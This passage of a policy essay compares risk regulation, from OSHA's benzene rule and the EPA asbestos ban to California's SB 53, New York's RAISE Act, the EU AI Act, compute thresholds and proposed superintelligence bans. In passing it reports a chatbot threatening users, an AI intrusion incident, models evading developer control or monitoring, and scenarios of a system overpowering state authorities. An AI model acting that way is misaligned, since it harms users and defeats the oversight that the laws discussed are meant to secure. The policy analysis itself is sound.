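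Stevens worried that OSHA's policy would let the agency impose enormous costs on one industry after another for little discernible benefit, because scientists had identified thousands of workplace substances as known or suspected causes of cancer. He thought such an open-ended power might be unconstitutional. Justice William Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, thought it was unconstitutional because Congress had avoided deciding how to weigh workers' lives against industrial resources and had left the choice to an official.

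Stevens explained "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person "might well" think it significant. Stevens left the agency to choose a point within this millionfold range. He said that OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could lean towards overprotection, as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions. This test is less strict than it first sounds, but still stricter than *Ethyl*, where the judges had refused to set any minimum probability.

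An estimate from the industry's own witness suggests how close OSHA may have been. He calculated that the cut would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, with a stable workforce, that comes to

$$\frac{2}{6} \times 45 = 15 \text{ deaths}, \qquad \frac{15}{30{,}000} = \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

The estimated risk is half the level that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. OSHA could perhaps have defended it as significant, but the agency rejected the estimate as too low, said no reliable calculation was possible, and argued that it did not need one.

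Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, asked what an agency should do when the data do not exist. Leukaemia can appear from two to more than 20 years after exposure. Employers had not monitored benzene levels properly in the past, and limits near 10 ppm were recent, so direct evidence about lower exposures would be unavailable for the foreseeable future. OSHA had heard 95 witnesses over 17 days, and expert after expert had told it that no safe level was known. Marshall thought that requiring numbers would either paralyse the Secretary or force him to deceive the public by presenting assumptions as measurements. In the meantime, the workers Congress had meant to protect would bear the risk.

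Marshall also noticed that the plurality might accept a very rough estimate, which would let OSHA reissue the same rule with better findings. That is roughly what happened. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit called it undisputed that benzene posed significant health risks (*In re United Steelworkers of America*), and in 1987 OSHA made the required finding and set the limit at 1 ppm. The test did not stop OSHA from regulating benzene, but it left the old limit in force for seven more years.

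The US Supreme Court had left open whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits. A year later, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), it upheld limits on cotton dust that OSHA had set without doing so. Under OSHA's statute, then, the agency must first show a significant risk, and after that the remaining limit is what industry can feasibly do.

### Ten years' work on asbestos

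The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required more. It let the EPA restrict a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk", but only by the "least burdensome" means that gave adequate protection. The agency began work on asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre that causes lung cancer, in 1979, and a panel reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future, at a cost of about $450 million to $800 million.

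Manufacturers sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had earlier struck down the benzene limit. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), three judges threw out most of the ban. They accepted that asbestos is toxic but objected mainly that the EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation and one with no asbestos manufacturing at all. The Act listed measures ranging from a total ban down to lighter ones such as warning labels. The judges read it as requiring the EPA to start with the lightest measure, work out the costs and benefits of each, and show that each was inadequate before moving to a stricter one.

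The judges also faulted the EPA for refusing to study the substitutes for asbestos. The ban on asbestos brakes and similar products was the best-supported part of the rule and would have accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved. But an engineering study commissioned by the EPA left it unclear whether older cars would stop safely with other brakes, and one of its authors expected the extra road deaths to outnumber the cancers avoided. Plastic water pipes posed a similar problem, since workers who make them can be exposed to vinyl chloride, which also causes cancer. The judges did not require the EPA to test every substitute, but they did require it to respond to credible evidence that one was harmful. That part of the ruling is hard to fault, since the MTBE that refiners used to replace lead in gasoline contaminated groundwater.

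The cost figures are less convincing than the judges made them sound. The ban on asbestos pipe would have cost $128 million to $227 million and saved about three lives, or $43 million to $76 million for each. In a footnote, the judges noted that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. But the EPA had counted lives saved over only 13 years, and asbestos diseases take much longer to appear. The judges reasonably blamed the agency for this and would not let it use the uncounted lives to justify the expense. The estimates of lives saved were therefore low partly because the EPA chose a poor period, and nobody in the case knew how many lives the ban would have saved.

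The judges did uphold one kind of ban that is relevant to new technology, covering asbestos products that nobody was making any more and future uses that nobody had yet invented. The manufacturers objected, with some reason, that no agency can weigh the costs and benefits of an unknown product. The judges answered that the Act covered a chemical that "will present" an unreasonable risk. Such a ban also would not close any factories, and anyone who later found a good use for asbestos could apply for a waiver.

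Rothschild (2024) recounts that the EPA gave up trying to use the Act to prohibit chemicals after 1991. The agency had trouble even learning about them. *A Second Act for Risk-Based Chemicals Regulation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the EPA needed information about a chemical before it could compel tests, but it needed the tests to get that information.

Congress changed both rules in the *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016). According to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *US Congress Passes Landmark TSCA Reform Legislation* (2016), the Act removed the "least burdensome" requirement and let the EPA demand tests by simple administrative order. The EPA must now ignore costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, as *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* notes, and it has seven years to choose a priority chemical, evaluate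 it and write any restrictions. The section on restrictions still provides for limited consideration of costs, according to McLean (2025).

In 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the EPA banned the known uses of chrysotile, the only raw asbestos that American companies still imported. Industry groups sued to weaken the rule, health groups sued to strengthen it, and the case went back to the Fifth Circuit. At the hearing in June 2026, a government lawyer said that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ban any chemical, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the groups suing. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case* (2026) reports that the judges spent part of the hearing asking whether any of the challengers had a right to sue.

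The EPA lost the asbestos case because it had to compare its ban with every milder measure, product by product. It had far better evidence of harm than OSHA had for low doses of benzene, and would probably have met a significant-risk test with ease. The case therefore doesn't prove, as people often claim, that requiring evidence paralyses regulators. A legislature could require evidence of a significant risk without also requiring those comparisons.

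### Permissionless innovation and evidence-based AI policy

The general form of this view, applied to new technology, is called permissionless innovation, which holds that people should be free to try new things by default, without first asking an official for permission. Its best-known advocate, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, argues in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation* (2020) that societies adapt to new technology by trial and error, and that even slowing new technology down would do profound damage to health, living standards and personal freedom. He adds that the law is not the only check on bad products. Google withdrew its $1,500 camera glasses from consumers within two years, partly because the public found them creepy.

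Thierer puts the burden of proof on those who want to slow a technology, requiring them to demonstrate harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". If the "or" means that any one of these is enough, a demonstrated danger of catastrophe would justify a restriction even if the catastrophe were improbable, and Thierer would be closer to the precautionary camp than he sounds. Learning by trial and error also requires that people survive the errors and can undo them, and whether they could is disputed for the gravest AI risks.

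In AI policy, people making the same demand usually call for "evidence-based" regulation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, did so in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the dangers of large AI models. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it poses beyond that of ordinary computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. Supporters of precaution see the same uncertainty as a reason for governments to act.

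Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made the case most carefully. They said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy, which implies that modest measures would need less evidence. The US government took up the broader argument in 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January, and in February Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

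### How a high bar can keep evidence from existing

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect several of these statements and reply to them. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but object that a government that waits for it may prevent anyone from gathering it, because AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it to themselves. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also warn firms against writing dangers down, since an injured customer's attorney might later show the document to a jury.

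They argue that the evidence that becomes public is skewed. Researchers can measure a model's score on a standard test much more easily than its effects on society, and a record without accidents provides little information about the risk of a disaster that has not happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had flown nine times before it exploded. Technology companies also pay for a large share of AI research. Five of the 17 researchers in Bommasani's group, including a vice-president at Meta, had business affiliations that their article did not list.

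Casper and colleagues compare such demands for evidence to those of the tobacco industry, which spent years calling for more research into whether smoking was harmful. The comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be insincere, but not that any particular demand is wrong, because the maker of a harmless product would ask for evidence too. The point about who holds the information is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives, and the old chemicals law had the same defect.

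Their remedy distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with an AI system, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement regulates process. They think weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 such rules, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine of the 15 in full and five in part, while the United States had one, a government AI safety institute. California has since enacted SB 53, which relies largely on process rules.

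### Disclosure and testing before restriction

The Benzene case itself supports this middle course. Stevens wrote that if OSHA set the limit at, say, 5 ppm, it could still require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less, and could lower the limit if the results showed that it had guessed wrong. OSHA faced a similar situation in 1985, when it found too little evidence of a significant risk in cottonseed mills, where workers breathe a dust like that in cotton mills. According to a US Department of Justice brief, all the medical experts still recommended health checks for the workers, partly to protect the most susceptible and partly to find out how large the risk was.

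People who want proof of risk first object to coercion, and information duties answer that objection only if they are cheap. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model practically negligible. That is plausible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training one, but it would be less plausible for an independent assessment of every version. Under OSHA's benzene rule, monitoring, medical tests, training and respirators made up all of the first-year running costs, which were at least $187 million. OSHA exempted workplaces with benzene levels below 0.5 ppm because testing there would have cost too much for what it achieved.

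A second worry is that reports will lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues reply that any such restrictions would come about because the information persuaded somebody, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is a good answer for anyone who sincerely wants policy to follow evidence, but it doesn't address a company's fear that officials will misread a frightening but harmless test result. To address that fear, the law should specify what kind of finding would justify the next step.

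The duty also needs a trigger that does not depend on already knowing the risk, or it will repeat the mistake of 1976. This is the best argument for compute thresholds, even though they are crude. If a threshold triggers only paperwork, it does little damage when it covers a few harmless models.

Supporters of precaution get less from the arrangement. Disclosure works well for harms that build up gradually or occur first on a small scale, because officials can read the early reports and act before the worst happens. It does little about a harm that arrives all at once, and it cannot reveal a dangerous ability that the tests miss. To protect the public from a disaster on the first day of release, a law would have to require the tests beforehand and keep the product off the market until somebody had read the results. Such a requirement is also a temporary ban, so the legislature would have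 to decide how long it may last and which results would end it.

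## The case for defining catastrophe in the statute

A legislature can leave officials less room to decide what counts as dangerous by stating in the statute how large a disaster it wants to prevent and how that disaster might happen. Companies can then check their plans against the text. A statute with a figure of 50 deaths also partly answers Justice Rehnquist's objection in the Benzene case that Congress had left the hard choice to an official, because elected members voted for the figure and have to defend it.

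A definition also makes it harder for officials to stretch a legal power. An official who dislikes a chatbot can justify acting against it under a law on "unreasonable risk" by citing a harm such as bad medical advice or a libel. If the law covers only events that kill more than 50 people, the official has to explain how the chatbot could kill that many. People who suffer smaller harms can still sue under the ordinary law on fraud, negligence and defective products.

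Listing feared disasters in the statute works better for dangers that are foreseen but poorly understood than for those nobody has thought of, because the list can't include the latter. Adding a broad clause to cover everything else makes the law somewhat less certain.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The legislation database AGORA reproduces the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition of "catastrophic risk" is one very long sentence with five conditions:

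1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. A developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model takes one of four routes. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; it does something, equally unsupervised, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

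All five conditions must hold, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm figures and the routes as if they were alternatives. That reading would make every escape from a developer's control a catastrophic risk. Under the statute, an escape counts as one only if it could kill or injure that many people or destroy that much property.

California's SB 53 sets a rule for the size of the harm, with exact figures, but uses a standard, "foreseeable and material," for its likelihood. Suppose a developer's own biologists think there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that somebody will use its model to release a lethal virus. The biologists might call that risk material, while the company's lawyers might call it remote, and SB 53 contains no number that would settle the argument. Being exact about the harm and vague about its likelihood is probably the best a drafter can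 do when nobody can estimate the probabilities.

The phrase "materially contribute" covers cases where someone else misuses a dangerous thing, as when a thief steals explosives from a quarry. A terrorist who follows a model's instructions is still the killer, but the model's help is enough to bring the attack within the statute's definition of catastrophe.

The single-incident condition excludes harms that build up across separate incidents. If swindlers use a model to commit 2,000 frauds of $1 million each, they take $2 billion, but no single fraud comes close to the damage threshold. The statute also doesn't define "incident", so lawyers could argue about whether a computer worm that damages 10,000 companies over a month is one incident or 10,000.

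The cyberattack route also has a gap. On its plain wording, it does not cover human hackers who direct a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, however much damage they do, because they are supervising the model. The weapons route has no such limit and applies to a model that helps a human.

SB 53 then excludes three things from the definition. The first is information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A chatbot that repeats a page of a microbiology textbook is therefore outside the definition, but a company can't excuse its chatbot by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, and the third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute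 to the harm.

The threshold of more than 50 deaths works as an order of magnitude, even if the exact cutoff is easy to mock. The company is assessing a possible future event, and no one can forecast the toll of an epidemic to the nearest person. Most of the weapons and attacks that people worry about would easily exceed the threshold if they succeeded at all.

### What the definition is for

The legal duties that depend on this definition are fairly light. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if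 someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney-general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

No clause sets a maximum acceptable risk. Companies choose their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and officials check what they say. A company could publish an assessment that found a serious chance of catastrophe and still release the model, if its own framework allowed this and its statements were true. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and 11 co-authors, defends this design as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

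The statute's provisions for checking developers are weaker. An earlier draft would have required developers to pay for annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted text only requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody, so a developer may not have to report that its AI system broke into a company's computers. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), Governor Newsom asked a group of experts in September 2026 to consider widening the definition to cover cases like an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two months later, the state published recommendations that go well beyond disclosure. They include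 baseline standards set by the state and mandatory independent testing, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature has not yet enacted them.

### The bill Newsom vetoed and the law New York weakened

SB 53 is the cautious successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The older bill used the term "critical harm" and defined it less exactly. It specified $500 million in damage but gave no number for "mass casualties," and its definition ended with a clause for other grave harms of comparable severity. That clause would have helped with dangers nobody had listed, but it left room for argument about what is comparable to a biological attack.

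The wording also mattered more in SB 1047, which would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that misjudged the risk would have broken the law. The bill's digest on LegiPlex describes a new Board of Frontier Models and yearly regulations to update which models the law covered. A version of the bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also covered some models made by adapting an existing large one, if the adaptation cost more than $10 million.

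Newsom's main complaint was that the earlier bill singled out large models whatever their risk and ignored risky small ones (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). SB 53 still uses size to decide which models it covers, but he signed it a year later, which suggests that he minded this crude measure less once it carried lighter duties.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in the same direction after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the basis of "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to make to a bill after passing it. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the amended definition of catastrophic risk as identical to California's.

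| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53, and RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | "mass casualties" or $500 million | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Routes | weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, unsupervised crimes, comparable grave harms | weapons, unsupervised crimes | weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks, unsupervised listed crimes, evading control |
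| Causal link | model causes or materially enables the harm | the same, with extra tests if a human does the harm | developer's activity materially contributes |
| Release of a dangerous model | forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | allowed, with disclosure |

The first RAISE text set extra tests for harm that a model caused through a person's actions. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the person's conduct had to be foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. If a cult used a chatbot to make nerve gas, the developer could argue that perhaps one user in 100 million would try this, so it was possible but hardly probable. The amendments removed most of that defence by deleting both phrases.

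They also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. New York ended up with a wider definition but weaker duties, a common compromise. A company has less reason to fight over the word "probable" when losing means filing a report. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds the same pattern across the American states, where the strictest proposals failed and the ones that passed resemble what the industry already does.

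The two laws still differ in ways that matter for compliance. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Its regulators can write binding rules, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the law. New York also allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

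Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, has not yet changed either statute. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the administration's position "outrageous" (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). But preempting these laws takes an act of Congress, and Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, reported in December 2026 that Congress was very unlikely to pass one before its session ended. He thinks a court challenge is the bigger threat.

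The FRONTIER Act, the bill closest to defining catastrophe in federal law, would copy much of the state definition. Two members of Congress introduced it in July 2026, and that version would apply the SB 53 and RAISE framework nationally and permanently preempt the states, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one of the two, Lori Trahan, released a revised text in November with a federal floor and a new category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The addition illustrates the main drawback of a closed list, since legislators already wanted to cover a danger missing from SB 53 when that law was barely a year old.

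### Systemic risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without figures for deaths or money. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to their customers.

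The EU's definition covers much more than California's. A model that made millions of hiring decisions slightly less fair could qualify under it without causing anywhere near 50 deaths. The EU definition is also much harder to apply, because officials have to decide what counts as a "significant" impact and as harm to "society as a whole".

Article 51 partly makes up for this by classifying models instead of risks. A model falls into the systemic-risk class if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission bases that decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, capability test results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact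 on the market.

The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception. California's compute threshold is part of the definition, so a developer cannot exempt a large model by arguing that it is harmless, and the state cannot extend the law to a small model that is dangerous. Developers of models in the EU's systemic-risk class must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can ultimately order a model off the market.

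An older EU law uses the same phrase differently. The Digital Services Act makes online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users assess the "systemic risks" of their services, but never defines the term. Article 34 instead names four groups of risk:

- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, children and personal well-being, along with gender-based violence.

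A platform's lawyers therefore know which subjects to investigate but have little guidance on how bad a problem must be before it is systemic. AI developers, by contrast, can find a test for what makes a risk systemic in the AI Act's definition, but that definition does not mention biological weapons. The voluntary code of practice does, along with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The European list is much like California's, but it adds manipulation and is in a document that officials can revise more easily than a statute.

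More fundamentally, the AI Act's definition ties risk too closely to the most advanced models. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. If a model released this year can guide a novice through making a toxin, it will be just as dangerous in two years, even if newer models are far ahead of it. But its capabilities would no longer match those of the most advanced models, and the risk would no longer be specific to models that do. A small model trained mainly on biology might also fall outside the definition, because its general abilities could be modest.

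One can defend the wording because new abilities usually appear first in the most advanced models, where nobody has experience of them. A definition that moves with the frontier keeps attention on those models without constant amendment. This is a good argument for duties to look for unknown dangers, but it works poorly for a known danger, such as a model's help with a toxin, which remains dangerous after newer models overtake it. The Commission might catch some of these cases through its power to designate a model by its impact, if it has the staff to find them.

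South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has separate rules for "high-impact" AI and for systems trained with large amounts of computation, but it does not define catastrophe. The Act defines high-impact AI by a list of uses, such as health care, energy and nuclear facilities. It imposes safety duties on systems trained with more computation than a presidential decree specifies. The government set that threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and can change it without going back to parliament.

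### How a compute threshold works

Four of these laws and bills, and the EU's presumption, use training computation to decide which models they cover. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins with a simple approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

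For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens,

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 2.4 \times 10^{25}$$

This is more than twice the EU's threshold and about a quarter of California's. The developer would have to notify the Commission but would have no duties under SB 53 for that model. To reach $10^{26}$ with the same data, the model would need about 830 billion parameters.

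SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. If the developer used another $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations on such training, the total would reach $1.04 \times 10^{26}$, making the model a frontier model under California law. A developer that keeps improving a model may cross the threshold months after it started.

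*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for this approach on the grounds that computation is a fairly good indicator of a model's capabilities and risks, and that a developer knows the amount before anyone has tested the model. Large training runs also need many expensive chips, which makes them hard to hide. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can use "scaling laws" to roughly predict what a planned model would be able to do, because ability rose fairly steadily with the computation spent on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

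That described the early 2020s. When officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*. Developers have since found other ways to improve models, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. SB 53 counts the computation a developer uses on a model and on the model it started from, but it doesn't clearly count the computation a separate "teacher" model used to write the training data.

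A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date in two ways. The 2024 paper found that the computation used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer goes from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ operations in about 20 months, and a threshold meant for a handful of models soon covers many. But if better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today will need about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years. Models with the ability that the legislature had in mind would then fall below the threshold.

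### Advanced models below the line

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Many used far fewer, according to a Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

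These disclosures badly weaken a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. A Claude model below that threshold is not a "frontier model" in California or New York, even if it is one of the best in the world. Anthropic would not have to publish SB 53's transparency report for it. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models. A company that trained only efficient models would not be a frontier developer at all, whatever its revenue. McCandlish said that relying solely on this threshold had already kept the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

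Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that they never meant the number to measure danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom convened after his veto, called the threshold an "initial filter" for finding developers who deserve a closer look. That answers the complaint about harmless models above the threshold, but Anthropic's figures show that some capable models fall below it, and no later stage catches them.

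The obvious fix is to lower the compute threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic had treated $10^{26}$ operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended $10^{25}$ for large developers. He expected the change to cover more of Anthropic's own models, because he believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a $10^{25}$ threshold would burden smaller developers and give the best-funded laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) says the leading models are near $10^{27}$. That figure and Anthropic's can both be right if the companies differ as much in efficiency as McCandlish thinks, but then the same number of operations would indicate quite different capabilities at different firms.

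A revenue test addresses much of Sacks's objection, since SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small firm can build a dangerous model. The California experts warned that tests based on a developer's size, such as its number of employees, may miss important developers, and they thought training computation might be the most attractive option for lawmakers.

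The other fix is to measure something closer to ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan replied that two of OpenAI's own models, GPT-4o and o3, had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable o3.

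Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. These probably track danger better than a count of operations. But a developer learns the results only after it has built the model, and it has some freedom to choose tests on which the model does badly. Courts would also find a "capability" threshold much harder to apply than a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The EU combines a presumption at a fixed number with a power to add models below it. This seems the most workable answer so far, although it returns to officials some of the discretion that a definition was supposed to remove.

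California's legislature anticipated some of this in SB 53's findings, which acknowledge that smaller or less advanced models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It also told the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. That list does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk". The department must prefer tests that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. All three criteria favour tests based on computation over the capability tests that Kaplan wants.

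## The case for banning superintelligence and its precursors

SB 53 lets a company build any model as long as it publishes its plans and reports accidents. Some campaigners think this approach cannot work for artificial superintelligence, because they doubt that anyone would survive an accident. They want the law to forbid such systems. Because it may be impossible to switch off a finished system, they also want the law to act on precursors, the signs that developers are getting close to building one. Two bills from September 2026, one in the British Parliament and one in the US Congress, would do this, but neither has become law.

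### Why the ban would have to come early

The United States survived the 50 years its regulators took to restrict lead in petrol, but supporters of a ban think superintelligence would leave no time for such a delay. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building it with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses what governments should do even if the chance of extinction is only 10 per cent, as some other experts think. It proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence until developers have proper safeguards, which might take decades.

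The 10 per cent figure is not based on any record of accidents, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such estimates fully applies. But anyone who accepts that figure, or even a much lower one, has a good reason to want the law to act before the last step to superintelligence, because nobody could learn from the mistake afterwards.

Some supporters would restrict research as well as finished systems. *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a single 2017 paper made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips. Another such discovery might let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. Governments would then have to watch millions of computers instead of a limited number of data centres, and their controls would probably fail sooner.

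These arguments support delay, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement likewise called for a conditional ban, but the two bills contain permanent bans. Under the British draft, even a superintelligence that everyone agreed was harmless would stay illegal, because the definition depends only on what a system can do.

### A system that could defeat the state

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers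 seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

The draft that ControlAI published beforehand, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition does not mention human intelligence.

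This avoids the argument about what makes a machine cleverer than a person, but it has some odd results. A program that could prove any theorem but could not threaten the state would be legal. A computer worm that could disable the army's communications might count as a superintelligence even if it were unintelligent in every other respect, because the draft's definition of AI covers any system that adapts in ways its developers did not fully specify. The draft is also unclear about whether the system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one.

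A ban on the finished system would be almost impossible to enforce. An inspector can't ask a model to overthrow the government to see whether it can. And if somebody did build a system that could render the police ineffective, the police could hardly be relied on to confiscate it. The precursor clauses therefore have to do most of the practical work. They cover three kinds of thing:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs that are essential to building a superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list computing power and may add others.
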